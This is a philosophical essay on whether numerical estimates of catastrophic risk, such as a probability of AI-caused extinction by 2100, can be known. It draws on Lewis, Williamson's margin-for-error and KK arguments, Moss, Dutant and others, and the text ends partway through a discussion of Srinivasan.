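# Precision and margins for error: can a numerical estimate of catastrophic risk be known?

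## What it would be to know a probability

People who estimate catastrophic risks often state them as single numbers, such as a 20 percent risk of AI catastrophe. "AI catastrophe" covers outcomes such as human extinction through AI and the permanent loss of human control over AI systems, so a complete estimate also specifies one of these outcomes and a date, e.g., human extinction from AI by 2100. Even a complete estimate raises two questions in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Could the speaker know that the risk is 20 percent? If so, what would that be knowledge of?

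Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that knowledge of a quantity, such as the height of a distant tree, requires a margin for error. Someone can know a claim about the tree's height only if the claim would still be true if the tree were slightly taller or shorter. A probability is also a quantity, but people use the word "probability" for several different things, and what counts as a slightly different probability depends on which of them the speaker means.

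### Chance, credence and evidential probability

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the American philosopher David Lewis describes a coin that will be tossed at noon. Its centre of mass is displaced, it fell heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and duplicate coins fell heads in about 90 percent of thousands of tosses. A question about the probability of heads at noon could be about the coin, somebody's state of mind, or the record of past tosses.

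A chance is a probability that belongs to a process in the world. Strictly, as Lewis pointed out, the chance of heads belongs to the whole set-up of coin, tosser, landing surface and air. It does not depend on what anyone believes, but it does depend on the time. In Lewis's example, someone walks through a labyrinth, tossing a coin at every branch. The chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42 percent at the entrance, 26 percent after half an hour of bad turns, 78 percent at a quarter to twelve, and 100 percent from the moment of arrival. Lewis thought chance made sense for single events as well as repeated ones, and only caution kept him from extending it to every proposition. If there is a chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, it need not be the same in 2050 as it is in 2026.

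Credence is a person's degree of confidence, given as a number from 0 to 1. Under what Lewis named the Principal Principle, anyone who is sure of a chance, and has no more direct evidence about the outcome, should have a credence equal to that chance. Lewis imagined someone who knows a coin's whole record of tosses and still remains sure that the chance of heads is 50 percent. That person's credence in heads should be 0.5, even though, as Lewis granted, remaining sure of the chance may be unreasonable.

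The record of past tosses, meanwhile, supports heads a good deal more strongly than that, perhaps to about 0.9. How strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, whatever anyone's confidence in it, is the claim's evidential probability. Lewis's essay makes do with chance and credence, but Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, gave evidential probability a definition. It starts from a prior distribution, an assignment of probabilities before any evidence, and counts everything that a person knows as that person's total evidence E. The evidential probability of a claim p is then

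Prob(p) = Prior(p and E) / Prior(E).

When there are finitely many equally weighted possibilities, the evidential probability of p is the proportion of those still open, given what the person knows, in which p is true. If ten remain open and the coin lands heads in nine of them, the evidential probability of heads is 0.9.

So a coin's chance of falling heads, the evidential probability that it will, and somebody's credence that it will may be three different numbers. Lewis's last example shows how a credence differs from an opinion about a chance. A person has credence 0.27 that the chance of heads is 50 percent, 0.22 that it is 35 percent, and 0.51 that it is 80 percent. The person's credence in heads should be the weighted sum, (0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62. Yet the person is sure that the chance is not 62 percent, because none of the three hypotheses gives that figure.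 The same arithmetic applies to an imaginary AI forecaster who is evenly divided between a 5 percent and a 35 percent chance of extinction by 2100. The forecaster's credence in extinction is 0.20, but the forecaster believes that the chance is 15 percentage points higher or lower than that.

Margins for error apply differently to chance and to evidential probability. A chance, like a length, is independent of the person who judges it, so a judgment can miss it by a little or a lot. The margin the judge needs depends on the method and on whether the chance could easily have been different. Lewis doubted whether anyone could design a coin toss so well that one could reasonably be sure of a chance of "50% exactly", and he offered radioactive decay as a substitute for readers who shared his doubt. Evidential probability, as Williamson defines it, varies with what the person knows, so the danger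 is that people misjudge the number by misjudging the extent of their own knowledge.

Credence is the odd case, because a person with a credence of 0.20 is not measuring anything merely by having it. One can ask whether the person knows that their credence is 0.20 rather than 0.21, but this is a question of self-knowledge, and from the answer a listener would learn only about the speaker's state of mind, not about AI. Some philosophers hold that a credence can itself be a piece of knowledge, a more interesting possibility that requires some background to explain.

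### Truth without luck

Only truths can be known, so someone who is confident that the risk is 20 percent when it is 3 percent does not know that it is 20 percent, however careful the work behind the figure. A true belief can also fall short of knowledge if it is true by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* retells the standard illustration, which comes from Bertrand Russell. A person looks at a clock that reads noon and correctly concludes that it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person has a good reason for the belief but does not know the time. An estimate of risk can also be right by luck, as when an analyst copies "20 percent" from the wrong row of a table and the right row happens to contain the same figure.

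Many epistemologists hold that knowledge requires safety, and that such cases lack it. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have been wrong in forming it as they did. What could easily have happened is what happens in close possibilities, which are situations that differ only slightly from the actual one. Had the person looked at the stopped clock a few minutes later, the same method would have led to a false belief, so the actual belief is unsafe. A belief can be safe even if the person does not hold it in every close possibility. Someone who sees a car coming knows that it is coming, even if a squirrel might easily have made them look the other way, because they would then have missed the car without forming a false belief about it.

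Defenders of safety disagree over how much error it allows. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson and Ernest Sosa allow no false belief in any close possibility, whereas Duncan Pritchard allows a few, as long as none are in the very closest possibilities. Williamson also denies that safety can settle doubtful cases mechanically, because which possibilities count as close depends partly on whether one is inclined to say that the person knows. On his view, the condition describes the structure of knowledge.

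Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, held that safety is "modal, not probabilistic, in structure". On this view, a belief's safety depends on whether error occurs in a close possibility, and a small probability of error does not by itself settle that. The distinction matters for claims about risk because a probability is already part of what the person believes. Someone who knows that the risk of a catastrophe is 20 percent is not 20 percent of the way to knowing that it will happen. The size of the figure does not determine whether the belief about it is safe.

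### Two views of probabilistic knowledge

Probabilistic knowledge is knowledge that something is likely to some degree. On what one may call the ordinary view, it is knowledge of a fact like any other, in this case a fact about a chance or an evidential probability. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, illustrated this with a lottery. Lottie knows that her ticket is one of 10,000 in a fair lottery with only one winning ticket. She therefore knows that her ticket's chance of losing is 0.9999, and she bets accordingly. Being cautious, she forms no belief about whether it *will* lose. In fact it wins. Williamson judged that Lottie was not mistaken about anything, since she believed only that the chance of losing was 0.9999, and it was. He added that one can rework the example with probabilities on Lottie's evidence in place of chances.

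If this is right, the outcome does not settle whether a speaker knew a risk. Someone who knew in 2026 that the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 20 percent would not be proved wrong if humanity survived past 2100. The same goes for ordinary past-tense statements. "It was probable yesterday that she would be in Spain today" is about yesterday's probabilities, and, as Williamson observed, the speaker's confidence yesterday does not make it true or false.

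Sarah Moss (2018), in her book *Probabilistic Knowledge*, defended a different view, on which credences themselves can be knowledge. A credence of 0.4 that it is raining can be knowledge in just the way that a full belief can. MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, explained that on Moss's account, believing that snow is likely is simply having a high credence in snow, not having a belief about objective probabilities, frequencies, the support that some body of evidence lends to snow, or anyone's confidence.

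On Moss's view, such a person knows a probabilistic content, which is a set of probability spaces, rather than a fact about chance or evidence. Each space consists of a collection of possible worlds (complete ways things might be) and an assignment of probabilities over them. For example, the content that snow is between 50 and 90 percent likely is the set of spaces that give snow a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. Easwaran (2018), in a review with the same title as Moss's book, *Probabilistic Knowledge*, stressed that these spaces are abstract mathematical devices and do not stand for particular chances or evidential probabilities. A person's own state of confidence is also a probability space, and the person believes a content if and only if that space is a member of the set.

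Moss leans towards imprecise credences, which represent a person's state of confidence with a set of probability spaces. Greco, in *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*, gave the example of whether he will have grandchildren who live past 200, a possibility he takes seriously but would find very hard to put a number on. For a person in such a state, believing a content means that every space in their set belongs to it.

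Knowledge must still be true and safe, and it is not obvious how a credence could be either. Moss gives a deflationary reply, which Pavese (2020) summarizes in *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action*. For it to be true that rain is likely is just for rain to be likely, and a person safely believes that rain is likely if they could not easily have believed it when rain was not likely. Whether this gives safety enough content is disputed. MacFarlane also raises a difficulty about truth. Someone who has thoroughly checked a coin and tossed it, but not yet looked at the result, seems to know that heads is 0.5 likely. When they look, they will come to know either that heads is certain or that tails is. Since only truths can be known, they cannot coherently claim to know now that heads is 0.5 likely and also expect their later belief to be knowledge.

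Moss holds that a credence can be well supported without being knowledge. Suppose that 60 percent of the people at a rodeo climbed the fence to avoid paying, and that nothing is known about Elwood except that he was in the audience. In MacFarlane's retelling, the statistics justify a credence of 0.6 that Elwood climbed the fence, but the organisers do not *know* that he is 0.6 likely to have done so, because they cannot rule out that he is an exception to the pattern.

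Pavese noted that one could accept Moss's claim that credences can be knowledge and reject her account of their content, or the reverse. The choice matters less for the question of precision than it may seem, because on either view what a person knows can be more or less precise.

### Exact, rough and one-sided claims

An exact claim assigns a probability one precise value, such as exactly 20 percent. A rough claim places the probability within a range. "Roughly" is vague in everyday speech, so in the examples that follow, "roughly 20 percent" means from 15 to 25 percent, inclusive. A one-sided claim places the probability above or below some value, such as above 10 percent.

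On the ordinary view each of these is a set of possible worlds. Williamson treats the claim that the evidential probability of p equals some number c as the set of worlds in which it does equal c, and he treats inequalities in the same way; claims about chance can have the same treatment. On Moss's view each is a set of probability spaces. Either way, one claim entails another when its set lies wholly inside the other's. If C is the proposition that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and μ stands for the probability assignment in a space, then in Moss's version

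{μ : μ(C) = 0.20} ⊂ {μ : 0.15 ≤ μ(C) ≤ 0.25} ⊂ {μ : μ(C) > 0.10}.

The claim that the risk is exactly 20 percent covers the narrowest set of values. It entails that the risk is roughly 20 percent, which entails that the risk is above 10 percent. The converses are false, since a risk of 23 percent is roughly but not exactly 20 percent, and a risk of 90 percent is above 10 percent but not roughly 20 percent. A rough claim entails a one-sided claim only if its entire band lies on the correct side of the threshold. "Roughly 20 percent" does not entail "above 18 percent", for example, because the band includes 16 percent. Two one-sided claims can also be jointly equivalent to a rough one. Saying that a risk is no lower than 15 percent and no higher than 25 percent is the same as saying that it is roughly 20 percent.

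A person who says "20 percent" may mean exactly 20 percent or, more weakly, roughly 20 percent. According to Easwaran, Moss compares some claims to "the meeting starts at 3:00", where the speaker means only that the meeting starts close enough to 3:00 for present purposes. Adding "exactly" tightens that standard, whereas adding "approximately" changes the content of the claim.

Someone whose imprecise credence covers every value from 0.15 to 0.25 believes, in Moss's sense, that the risk is between 15 and 25 percent, but not that it is exactly 20 percent. Someone with a single credence of 0.20 believes both, and also that the risk is above 10 percent. These beliefs may all be true without all being knowledge. If the true figure is 20 percent and an analyst arrives at it by a method that could just as easily have produced 18 or 22, the result was partly luck. But the belief that the figure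 lies between 15 and 25 percent would have been true with any of the three results.

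## A distant tree and the margin for error in knowledge

The analyst who could just as easily have arrived at 18 or 22 percent is in a similar position to Mr Magoo, a character in Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Magoo looks out of his window at a distant tree and wonders how tall it is. He has no tape measure, has been told nothing about the tree, and is not especially good at judging heights. *Mr. Magoo's Mistake* (Sharon and Spectre, 2008) retells the example with a tree 666 inches tall. Magoo can see that it is not 60 or 6,000 inches tall, but he cannot tell its height to the nearest inch.

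Williamson had already argued in a 1992 paper, "Inexact Knowledge", that knowledge of this kind needs a margin for error.

### From poor eyesight to a margin

Suppose Magoo correctly judges that the tree is 666 inches tall. A tree of 665 or 667 inches would have looked much the same to him, and he could easily have judged that it was 666 inches tall too. His belief is therefore unsafe, and Williamson concluded that Magoo is merely guessing. Negative judgments have the same weakness. If Magoo correctly judges that the tree is not 665 inches tall, he could easily have judged the same of a 665-inch tree.

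At that distance, anybody's margin for error is probably larger than an inch. Let m be the actual margin and h the tree's actual height. Under the margin-for-error principle, Magoo knows a claim about the height only if the claim is true at every height from h − m to h + m.

So Magoo never knows the exact height. The claim that the tree is exactly h tall is true only at h, and if m is greater than zero, other heights always fall within the margin. This limit comes from his way of finding out the height, not from the tree. As Sharon and Spectre point out, if he measured a tree of 101 inches, he could know that it was not 100 inches tall. A tape measure also has a margin, but a much smaller one.

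Rough claims fare better, though truth alone is not enough for them either. Let the margin be 5 feet, and take the claim that the tree is between 50 and 70 feet tall. If the tree is 60 feet tall, the claim is true at every height from 55 to 65, and Magoo may know it. If the tree is 52 feet tall, the claim is still true, but it is false at 48 feet, which is within the margin, so he does not know it. In general, he can know that the height lies between a and b only if

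a + m ≤ h ≤ b − m.

Magoo can know that the tree's height lies within a band only if the true height is at least m, his margin for error, from both edges. No height meets this condition if the band is narrower than 2m, so with a margin of 5 feet he cannot know that the height lies within any band narrower than 10 feet.

The same inequality would apply to a forecaster whose judgments of some probability had a margin for error of 3 percentage points. The forecaster could know that the probability was roughly 20 percent, meaning 15 to 25, only if it was between 18 and 22. A claim that the probability is above 10 percent needs a margin on only one side, so the forecaster could know it if the probability was anywhere above 13 percent.

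The principle gives only a necessary condition for knowledge. In his formal models, Williamson also assumed the converse, that Magoo knows every claim that is true throughout the interval. Real people overlook many such claims, but the assumption lets us calculate the most that Magoo could know. If the margin is 5 feet and the tree is 60 feet tall, he can know at most that its height is between 55 and 65 feet.

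### Knowing that one knows

Williamson used the margin to argue against the KK principle, that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it. He assumes the principle and derives a contradiction. The version below uses a margin of one inch and the heights that Sharon and Spectre use.

1. By looking at the tree, Magoo knows that it is not 3 inches tall.
2. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows this.
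3. He also knows that his eyesight is too poor to tell a tree of 4 inches from a tree of 3 inches. He therefore knows that if he knows that the tree is not 3 inches tall, then it is not 4 inches tall either.
4. From steps 2 and 3 he deduces, and so comes to know, that the tree is not 4 inches tall.
5. He repeats the reasoning with 4 inches in place of 3, then with 5 inches, and so on. After 663 rounds he knows that the tree is not 666 inches tall.

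But the tree *is* 666 inches tall, and nobody can know a falsehood. The argument has four premises besides the KK principle: Magoo knows something by looking, he knows only truths, he can extend his knowledge by deduction, and he knows the limits of his eyesight. Williamson judged the KK principle the least plausible of the five and gave it up.

Magoo does not have to know his margin precisely. Dutant noted in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection* that the argument also works if Magoo's error is always substantially more than a tenth of an inch and he knows that it is at least a tenth. It then takes more, shorter steps. The argument may look like a sorites paradox, in which a bald man gains one hair at a time and never seems to stop being bald. That paradox depends on the vagueness of "bald", whereas Williamson held that his argument would work even if "knows" were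 perfectly precise.

Without the KK principle, one can work out how much harder it is to know that one knows. Suppose again that the tree is 60 feet tall and the margin is 5 feet. For Magoo to know that he knows a claim, he would have to know it if the tree were any height from 55 to 65 feet. At 65 feet, he would know the claim only if it was true up to 70 feet, and at 55 feet, only if it was true down to 50. So knowing that he knows requires the claim to be true from 50 to 70 feet. Each further level of knowing adds another m on both sides, so a third level requires 45 to 75 feet, and n levels require 60 ± 5n.

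Magoo can therefore know that the tree is between 55 and 65 feet tall without being able to know that he knows it. He can't know even very weak claims at every level. He knows at eleven levels that the tree is at least a foot tall, but not at twelve, because the interval for the twelfth level includes a height of zero. Dutant found this surprising, since it seems that Magoo could know at any number of levels that the tree is taller than a thousandth of an inch.

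In the formal model, the failure arises because small differences add up. A height is "open" if it is consistent with everything Magoo knows. When the tree is 60 feet tall, 65 is open but 70 is not. When the tree is 65 feet tall, 70 is open. Williamson proved that a model of this sort contains a counterexample to the KK principle if and only if it contains three cases related in this way.

A condition is luminous if, whenever it holds, one is in a position to know that it holds. If Williamson is right, knowing something about a tree is not luminous. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, argued that the margin-for-error argument may succeed against the luminosity of knowledge but does not straightforwardly extend to belief. If so, someone who believes that a risk is roughly 20 percent could be well placed to know that they believe this but poorly placed to know whether the belief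 is knowledge.

### A margin that grows with the error

In the model with a fixed margin, what Magoo can know depends on how tall the tree is but not on how tall it looks to him. This can give odd results. Suppose that a 50-foot tree looks 60 feet tall to him. With a fixed margin of 5 feet, the most he could know is that the tree is between 45 and 55 feet tall. He would then know that it is not 60 feet tall, even though it looks that tall to him.

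Williamson later built models that represent both appearance and reality. In *Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic* (2013) he used models in which a person's ignorance increases as the gap between the two widens. Let a be the height that the tree appears to have. Then a height y is open when it lies no further from a than the true height does, plus m:

|y − a| ≤ |h − a| + m.

Suppose a tree looks 60 feet tall to Magoo, and m is 5 feet. If the tree is 60 feet tall, he knows that it is between 55 and 65 feet tall. If it is really 50 feet tall, he knows only that it is between 45 and 75 feet tall. The tree looks the same to him in both cases, but he knows much less about its height when it looks taller than it is.

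The KK principle still fails. Suppose the tree is 60 feet tall and looks 60 feet tall. A height of 65 feet is then open, and if the tree were 65 feet tall but still looked 60, the open heights would run from 50 to 70. Each further level of knowing adds 5 feet to each side, as before.

Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, gave a separate reason to prefer a margin that grows. People often know that they cannot rule out any of several particular values. Someone looking at the tree may know, for example, that they can rule out neither 59 feet nor 60. A model with a fixed margin doesn't allow this. If the tree is 60 feet tall, then for all Magoo knows it is 55, and if it were, he would know that it was no taller than 60. For all he knows it is 65, and if it were, he would know that it was no shorter than 60. So 60 feet is the only height that he could know he cannot rule out.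 Dutant and Rosenkranz, who used the hand of a clock rather than a tree, showed that the problem remains even if the person is unsure how wide their own margin is.

If the margin grows with the error, the problem goes away. Magoo could not rule out any height from 50 to 70 feet if the tree were 55 or 65 feet tall. He can therefore know of each height from 55 to 65 that he cannot rule it out. Dutant and Rosenkranz also considered a version in which the margin grows only on the side where the error lies. If a tree looked 60 feet tall but was 50, the range he could not rule out would then be 45 to 65 instead of 45 to 75. They saw merit in both versions, but Magoo cannot know the exact height under either.

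The growing-margin rule also implies that a person may know less than they have good reason to believe. Weatherson's *Margins and Errors* illustrates this with a digital scale that has a margin of 10 grams and displays 832 grams for an object of 830 grams. The user has good reason to believe that the mass is between 822 and 842 grams, and it is. But even a perfect reading of 830 would not have enabled the user to rule out 821 grams, and Weatherson thought it implausible that a slightly wrong reading would. The belief is therefore justified and true but is not knowledge. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who published the first well-known examples in 1963. Under the growing-margin rule, the user knows only that the mass is between 820 and 844 grams.

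Weatherson made an exception for samples. An experimenter surveys 500 people chosen at random and finds that 28 percent have some characteristic, when the true figure for the population is 26 percent. If the margin is 4 points, Weatherson was willing to grant that the experimenter knows the population figure is between 24 and 32 percent. The survey measured the 500 people perfectly, and the difference comes from random sampling, so the survey doesn't need adjusting, unlike a scale that is 2 grams out. This exception matters for probabilities because people often estimate them from samples.

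Not everyone accepts the growing margin. *A note on Williamson’s Gettier cases in epistemic logic* argues that someone who thinks that knowledge is justified true belief can reasonably reject Williamson's rule for which values are open and adopt a different one. That dispute is about what a person knows when appearances are slightly wrong, so it does not affect Magoo's limited ability to tell one inch from the next when appearances are right.

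### Rough knowledge from a wrong number

Suppose a tree looks 60 feet tall to Magoo but is actually 57. Under the growing margin, heights from 52 to 68 feet remain open, so he can know that the tree is between 50 and 70 feet tall. But if he first judges it to be exactly 60 feet tall and infers the 50-to-70 range from that, his premise is false. Since Ted Warfield published a paper on the subject in 2005, philosophers have disagreed about whether anyone can gain knowledge by inference from a false premise.

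*No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge* (Hofmann and Kohl, 2025) discusses a simplified form of Warfield's best-known example. A woman counts 53 people in a room, although there are really 52, and concludes that there are fewer than 100. She seems to know this. Warfield thought she knows it by inference from her false belief that there are 53 people. Other philosophers say she also believes that there are *approximately* 53 people, which is true and can support the conclusion. Hofmann and Kohl object that it is unclear whether people in her position have such a belief, or rely on it if they do.

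On Hofmann and Kohl's own account, she relies on knowing that her count came to 53, which is true however many people are in the room, and that her counts in such conditions are accurate to within about five. Together these facts support the conclusion that there are fewer than 100 people. She may also believe, falsely, that there are exactly 53, but her conclusion doesn't depend on that belief, so she has knowledge *despite* a falsehood and not *from* one. Hofmann and Kohl added that anyone who thinks knowledge can come from a false premise needs to explain why it does so here but not in those Gettier cases where a person also reasons from a false premise to a true belief that is not knowledge.

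All the parties agree that someone can know a rough claim even if their exact figure is wrong. Hofmann and Kohl's account differs in practice by requiring the person to know something about their own accuracy. This may be too strict in easy cases. A child who counts 53 people and concludes that there are fewer than 100 seems to know it, even if the child has never thought about how people miscount. The requirement is more plausible when the range is narrow. Someone who counts 53 and concludes that the number is between 48 and 58 needs some idea of how far off their counts tend to be.

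Magoo's case is less clear, because Hofmann and Kohl do not count mere looking as a measurement. They consider someone who sees a 120-inch tree, wrongly believes that it is between 90 and 110 inches tall, and concludes that it is less than 200 inches tall. In their view, the person knows this conclusion if they also have a weaker belief that amounts to knowledge, such as that the tree is between 70 and 130 inches tall, but not if the person has neither such a belief nor relevant background knowledge about trees.

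Numerical risk estimates often come from models, and Hofmann and Kohl treat models much as they treat counts. A competent user infers from a model's output that the true value lies within some interval, and uses background knowledge to decide how wide that interval is. If so, an analyst whose model gives 20 percent when the true risk is 18 percent could know that the risk is between 15 and 25 percent, but only if the analyst knows something about how far off the model is likely to be.

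### Objections to the argument against KK

The most common reply to Williamson accepts the margin but denies that Magoo can apply it repeatedly. Sharon and Spectre observed that the margin concerns what Magoo knows "just by looking". He sees that the tree is not 3 inches tall and infers that it is not 4 inches tall. But he knows the second fact partly by inference, and nothing about his eyesight entitles him to repeat the step with knowledge gained by reasoning, so the argument stops after one round.

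Dokic and Égré (2009) took a similar approach in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, distinguishing perceptual from non-perceptual knowledge. They held that the KK principle and the margin-for-error principle can both be true, as long as each applies to the right sort of knowledge. Dutant objected that this makes the word "know" ambiguous.

In *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, Cohen (2023) agreed with Dokic and Égré that the argument breaks down, but thought they were wrong to attribute this to a division between perception and reflection. Cohen's example doesn't involve perception. Aya and Bob teach a class together, and Aya tells the students that there will be no quiz on Monday. Bob, who couldn't reach Aya, tells them that there will be a quiz that week, and that if they know *from what Aya told them* that there is no quiz on a certain day, then there is none on the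 following day either. The students can rule out Monday and then Tuesday, but not Wednesday, because they don't know from Aya alone that there is no quiz on Tuesday. Cohen concluded that Magoo can likewise use what he knows about his margin only once.

Williamson can reply to all three by appealing to safety. Suppose that the tree is 666 inches tall, the margin is one inch, and Magoo can tell just by looking that the tree is not 664 inches tall. He infers that it is not 665 inches tall. If it had been 665, he could easily have made the same judgment by looking, drawn the same inference, and been wrong. His inferred belief is therefore unsafe too, even though he did not form it just by looking. Cohen anticipated a reply of this kind and answered that, even if every state of knowledge has some margin, the margin need not be the same for all of them. When knowledge comes from both looking and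 reasoning, it is hard to say which cases are similar enough to matter. But they seem easy to identify in this example, since Magoo reasons in the same way about two trees that differ by an inch. Williamson's argument is therefore stronger than Cohen's here, at least where the inference is so short.

This objection, if correct, undermines only the argument against the KK principle. Sharon and Spectre, Dokic and Égré, and Cohen all accept a margin for error in what Magoo learns by sight, so none of them says he knows the tree's exact height.

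Dutant's objection goes deeper, because he changed the margin itself. With a fixed margin of 5 feet, Magoo can know that the tree is between 55 and 65 feet tall only if it is exactly 60. The fact that he knows this would then imply the tree's exact height, which he doesn't know, and Dutant saw no reason why knowledge must work this way. Following the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, he proposed measuring the margin from Magoo's estimate instead of from the true height. If Magoo is never wrong by more than 5 feet, an estimate of 60 guarantees that the tree is between 55 and 65 feet tall. He knows this wherever the true height falls in that range, even if it is 55 or 65 feet.

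For a tree that looks 60 feet tall, and a margin of 5 feet, the open heights under the different rules are:

| True height | Fixed margin | Growing margin | Margin around the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 feet | 55–65 | 55–65 | 55–65 |
| 57 feet | 52–62 | 52–68 | 55–65 |
| 50 feet | 45–55 | 45–75 | Impossible, since the error exceeds 5 feet |

Every interval in the table is at least 10 feet wide. Dutant's rule lets Magoo know that the tree's height is within a band even when the true height is at the band's edge, but he never knows the exact height, because he could have made the same estimate of a slightly different tree. The rule still blocks the argument against the KK principle. In Halpern's version, Magoo's estimate is the same in every case he can't rule out, so if he knows that the tree is between 55 and 65 feet tall, he also knows that he knows it, and so on. A defender of the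 KK principle, such as Robert Stalnaker, could therefore accept that all judgments of height are inexact.

Dutant did not think the KK principle always holds either. Magoo might misjudge his own estimate. Suppose his estimates are accurate to within an inch, and he estimates a tree at 100 inches, so he knows it is not 98. If he cannot be sure that his estimate was 100 and not 99, then for all he knows it was 99, which would not have ruled out 98. Then he knows that the tree is not 98 inches tall but does not know that he knows it. On this view, the margin at each further level depends on how accurately people judge their own states of mind.

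The weak point of Dutant's rule is its sharp limit on error. If Magoo can be wrong by 4 feet 11 inches, presumably he could easily have been wrong by 5 feet 1 inch. Weatherson made the same point about his scale. If an instrument is off by 95 percent of its margin, it could have been off by 105 percent, so a belief in a range that only just includes the true value is unsafe. The last column of the table is therefore too optimistic when the true height is near the edge of the band.

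Simon Goldstein, in *Iterated Knowledge*, took a position between Williamson's and that of KK defenders such as Stalnaker. A person "omega knows" something if they know it, know that they know it, and so on without end. People omega know everything they know if the KK principle is true, but almost nothing about ordinary matters if knowledge requires a fixed margin for error. Goldstein rejected both results and argued that omega knowledge is different from knowledge, but that people need a good deal of it to speak and act as they do. For example, it sounds odd to say, "The tree is at least 80 feet tall, but I don't know whether I know that."

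In Goldstein's argument about action, a tree looks 100 feet tall, and pressing a button will kill an innocent person if the tree is less than 80 feet tall. Goldstein thought that one may press the button only if the tree is at least 80 feet tall. He also held that if one may do something only when a condition is met, one may do it only when one *knows* that the condition is met. Applied repeatedly, this rule requires one to omega know that the tree is at least 80 feet tall, which means knowing it, knowing that one knows it, and so on without end. With a true height of 100 feet and a fixed margin of 5, a person would have only four levels of this knowledge, and so would never be allowed to press the button. A follower of Williamson could avoid this by denying that the rule applies to itself.

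Goldstein offered three principles that allow omega knowledge without bringing back the KK principle. He compared their drawbacks and thought that the best theory would accept only one of them. The first is that anyone who knows that they know something omega knows it. The second is that if someone knows something, nothing they know rules out their omega knowing it. The third replaces the fixed margin with one that can vary with the tree's height but is always greater than zero. For example, the margin might be 5 feet when the tree is 60 feet tall, 2.5 feet when it is 65, 1.25 feet when it is 67.5, and so on, halving each time. However many levels of knowing we add, the total never reaches 70 feet, so Magoo can omega know that the tree is under 70.

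Even if the margin for error varies, Magoo cannot know the tree's exact height, because there is some margin at every height. Goldstein's other two principles concern only the levels of knowing, so they do not improve Magoo's ability to judge the height by sight. Goldstein therefore challenges Williamson's pessimism about higher levels of knowledge, but not the limit on exact knowledge.

### Objections to the margin itself

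An objector would have to eliminate the margin entirely for Magoo to know the exact height. Some philosophers have tried to undermine the margin by attacking safety, using examples in which a person seems to know something they could easily have been wrong about. Dutant reports Williamson's answer that such examples count at most against safety as a general requirement, not against the narrow claim about Magoo and the tree. Dutant added that anyone who rejects the narrow claim seems to allow Magoo to know that a 99-inch tree is not 100 inches tall, which is hard to reconcile with his knowledge being inexact.

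Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objected instead that Williamson's argument fails when the quantity has the same value in every close possibility. A tree's height usually differs across close possibilities, because a 666-inch tree could easily have grown an inch more or less.

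## Coins and an asteroid: probabilities that can be known closely

A fair coin seems different. Most people would say it has a 50 percent probability of landing heads. They would mean exactly 50 percent, not an estimate that could be off by a point or two, and they seem to know that the figure is right.

Mahtani's objection suggests how this could be knowledge. If the probability of heads is the same in every close possibility, Williamson's argument gives no reason to think that knowing it requires a margin for error. Mahtani rejected two responses to her objection and concluded that Williamson's account of inexact knowledge is not compelling. Williamson had made a similar exception in his argument about luminosity. Srinivasan (2013) notes in *Are We Luminous?* that the luminosity argument does not work for a condition that always holds if it ever holds, although Williamson hinted at another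 argument for such conditions.

### Two ways of being easily wrong

Whether the probability of heads is fixed depends on which kind of probability one means. The chance of heads depends partly on the coin's shape, and a mint could easily have struck the coin with its centre of mass slightly to one side. The chance might then have been 50.1 percent, and people would still have called it exactly 50. So Lewis was probably right to doubt that anyone knows the chance of heads exactly, though people may well know that it lies between 49 and 51 percent.

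The evidential probability of heads is a better candidate for being known exactly. Suppose everything a person knows bears equally on heads and tails. The two probabilities must then be equal, and since they add up to 1, each is exactly 0.5. Someone who reasons like this works the number out instead of measuring it, so they cannot be slightly off and get 0.51. They could still be badly wrong if, for example, they had forgotten that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. But if they could not easily have made that kind of mistake, they seem to know an exact probability.

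A probability can be fixed without being known exactly. The half-life of a radioactive substance is defined as the time in which each of its atoms has a 50 percent chance of decaying, so anybody who understands the word knows that chance exactly. The chance that an atom will decay within the next hour is just as fixed, because it follows from physical laws that could not easily have been different, but physicists have to measure it. Even if the chance is exactly 20 percent and a physicist's instruments give 20 percent, they could easily have given 20.1.

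So someone could easily have been wrong about a probability in two ways. The probability might easily have been different while the person's judgment stayed the same, as with the minted coin, or the person might have judged differently while the probability stayed the same, as with the atom. Mahtani's objection removes only the first danger.

To know something, a person must hold a belief that could not easily have been false, and must have formed it in a way that could not easily have led them to a false belief about the same matter. The second condition is easy to overlook in the physicist's case because her belief that the chance is exactly 20 percent meets the first. It is true in every close possibility in which she holds it. A lucky guess that 17 times 23 is 391 also meets the first condition, since arithmetic could not have been different, but it fails the second because the guesser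 could easily have said 381.

### What people are disposed to judge

Srinivasan's defence of margins for error gives a reason to think that someone who judges a probability could nearly always have judged it slightly differently. Her example, taken from Williamson, is a woman who wakes up freezing and warms up so slowly that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next. By noon she feels hot. Williamson argued that she does not know she feels cold at the last moment when she does, because a millisecond later she would still believe it, falsely. Critics such as Selim Berker asked why she could not stop believing that she feels cold exactly when she stops feeling cold, in which case all her beliefs would be true.

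Srinivasan answered that the woman must avoid false beliefs both that morning and in the other ways the morning could easily have gone, and that human dispositions are too coarse for this. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes it contains a lot is disposed to believe the same of a jar of 999, even if on some occasion they don't. Srinivasan presented this as an empirical assumption about creatures like us and allowed that other possible creatures might be different.

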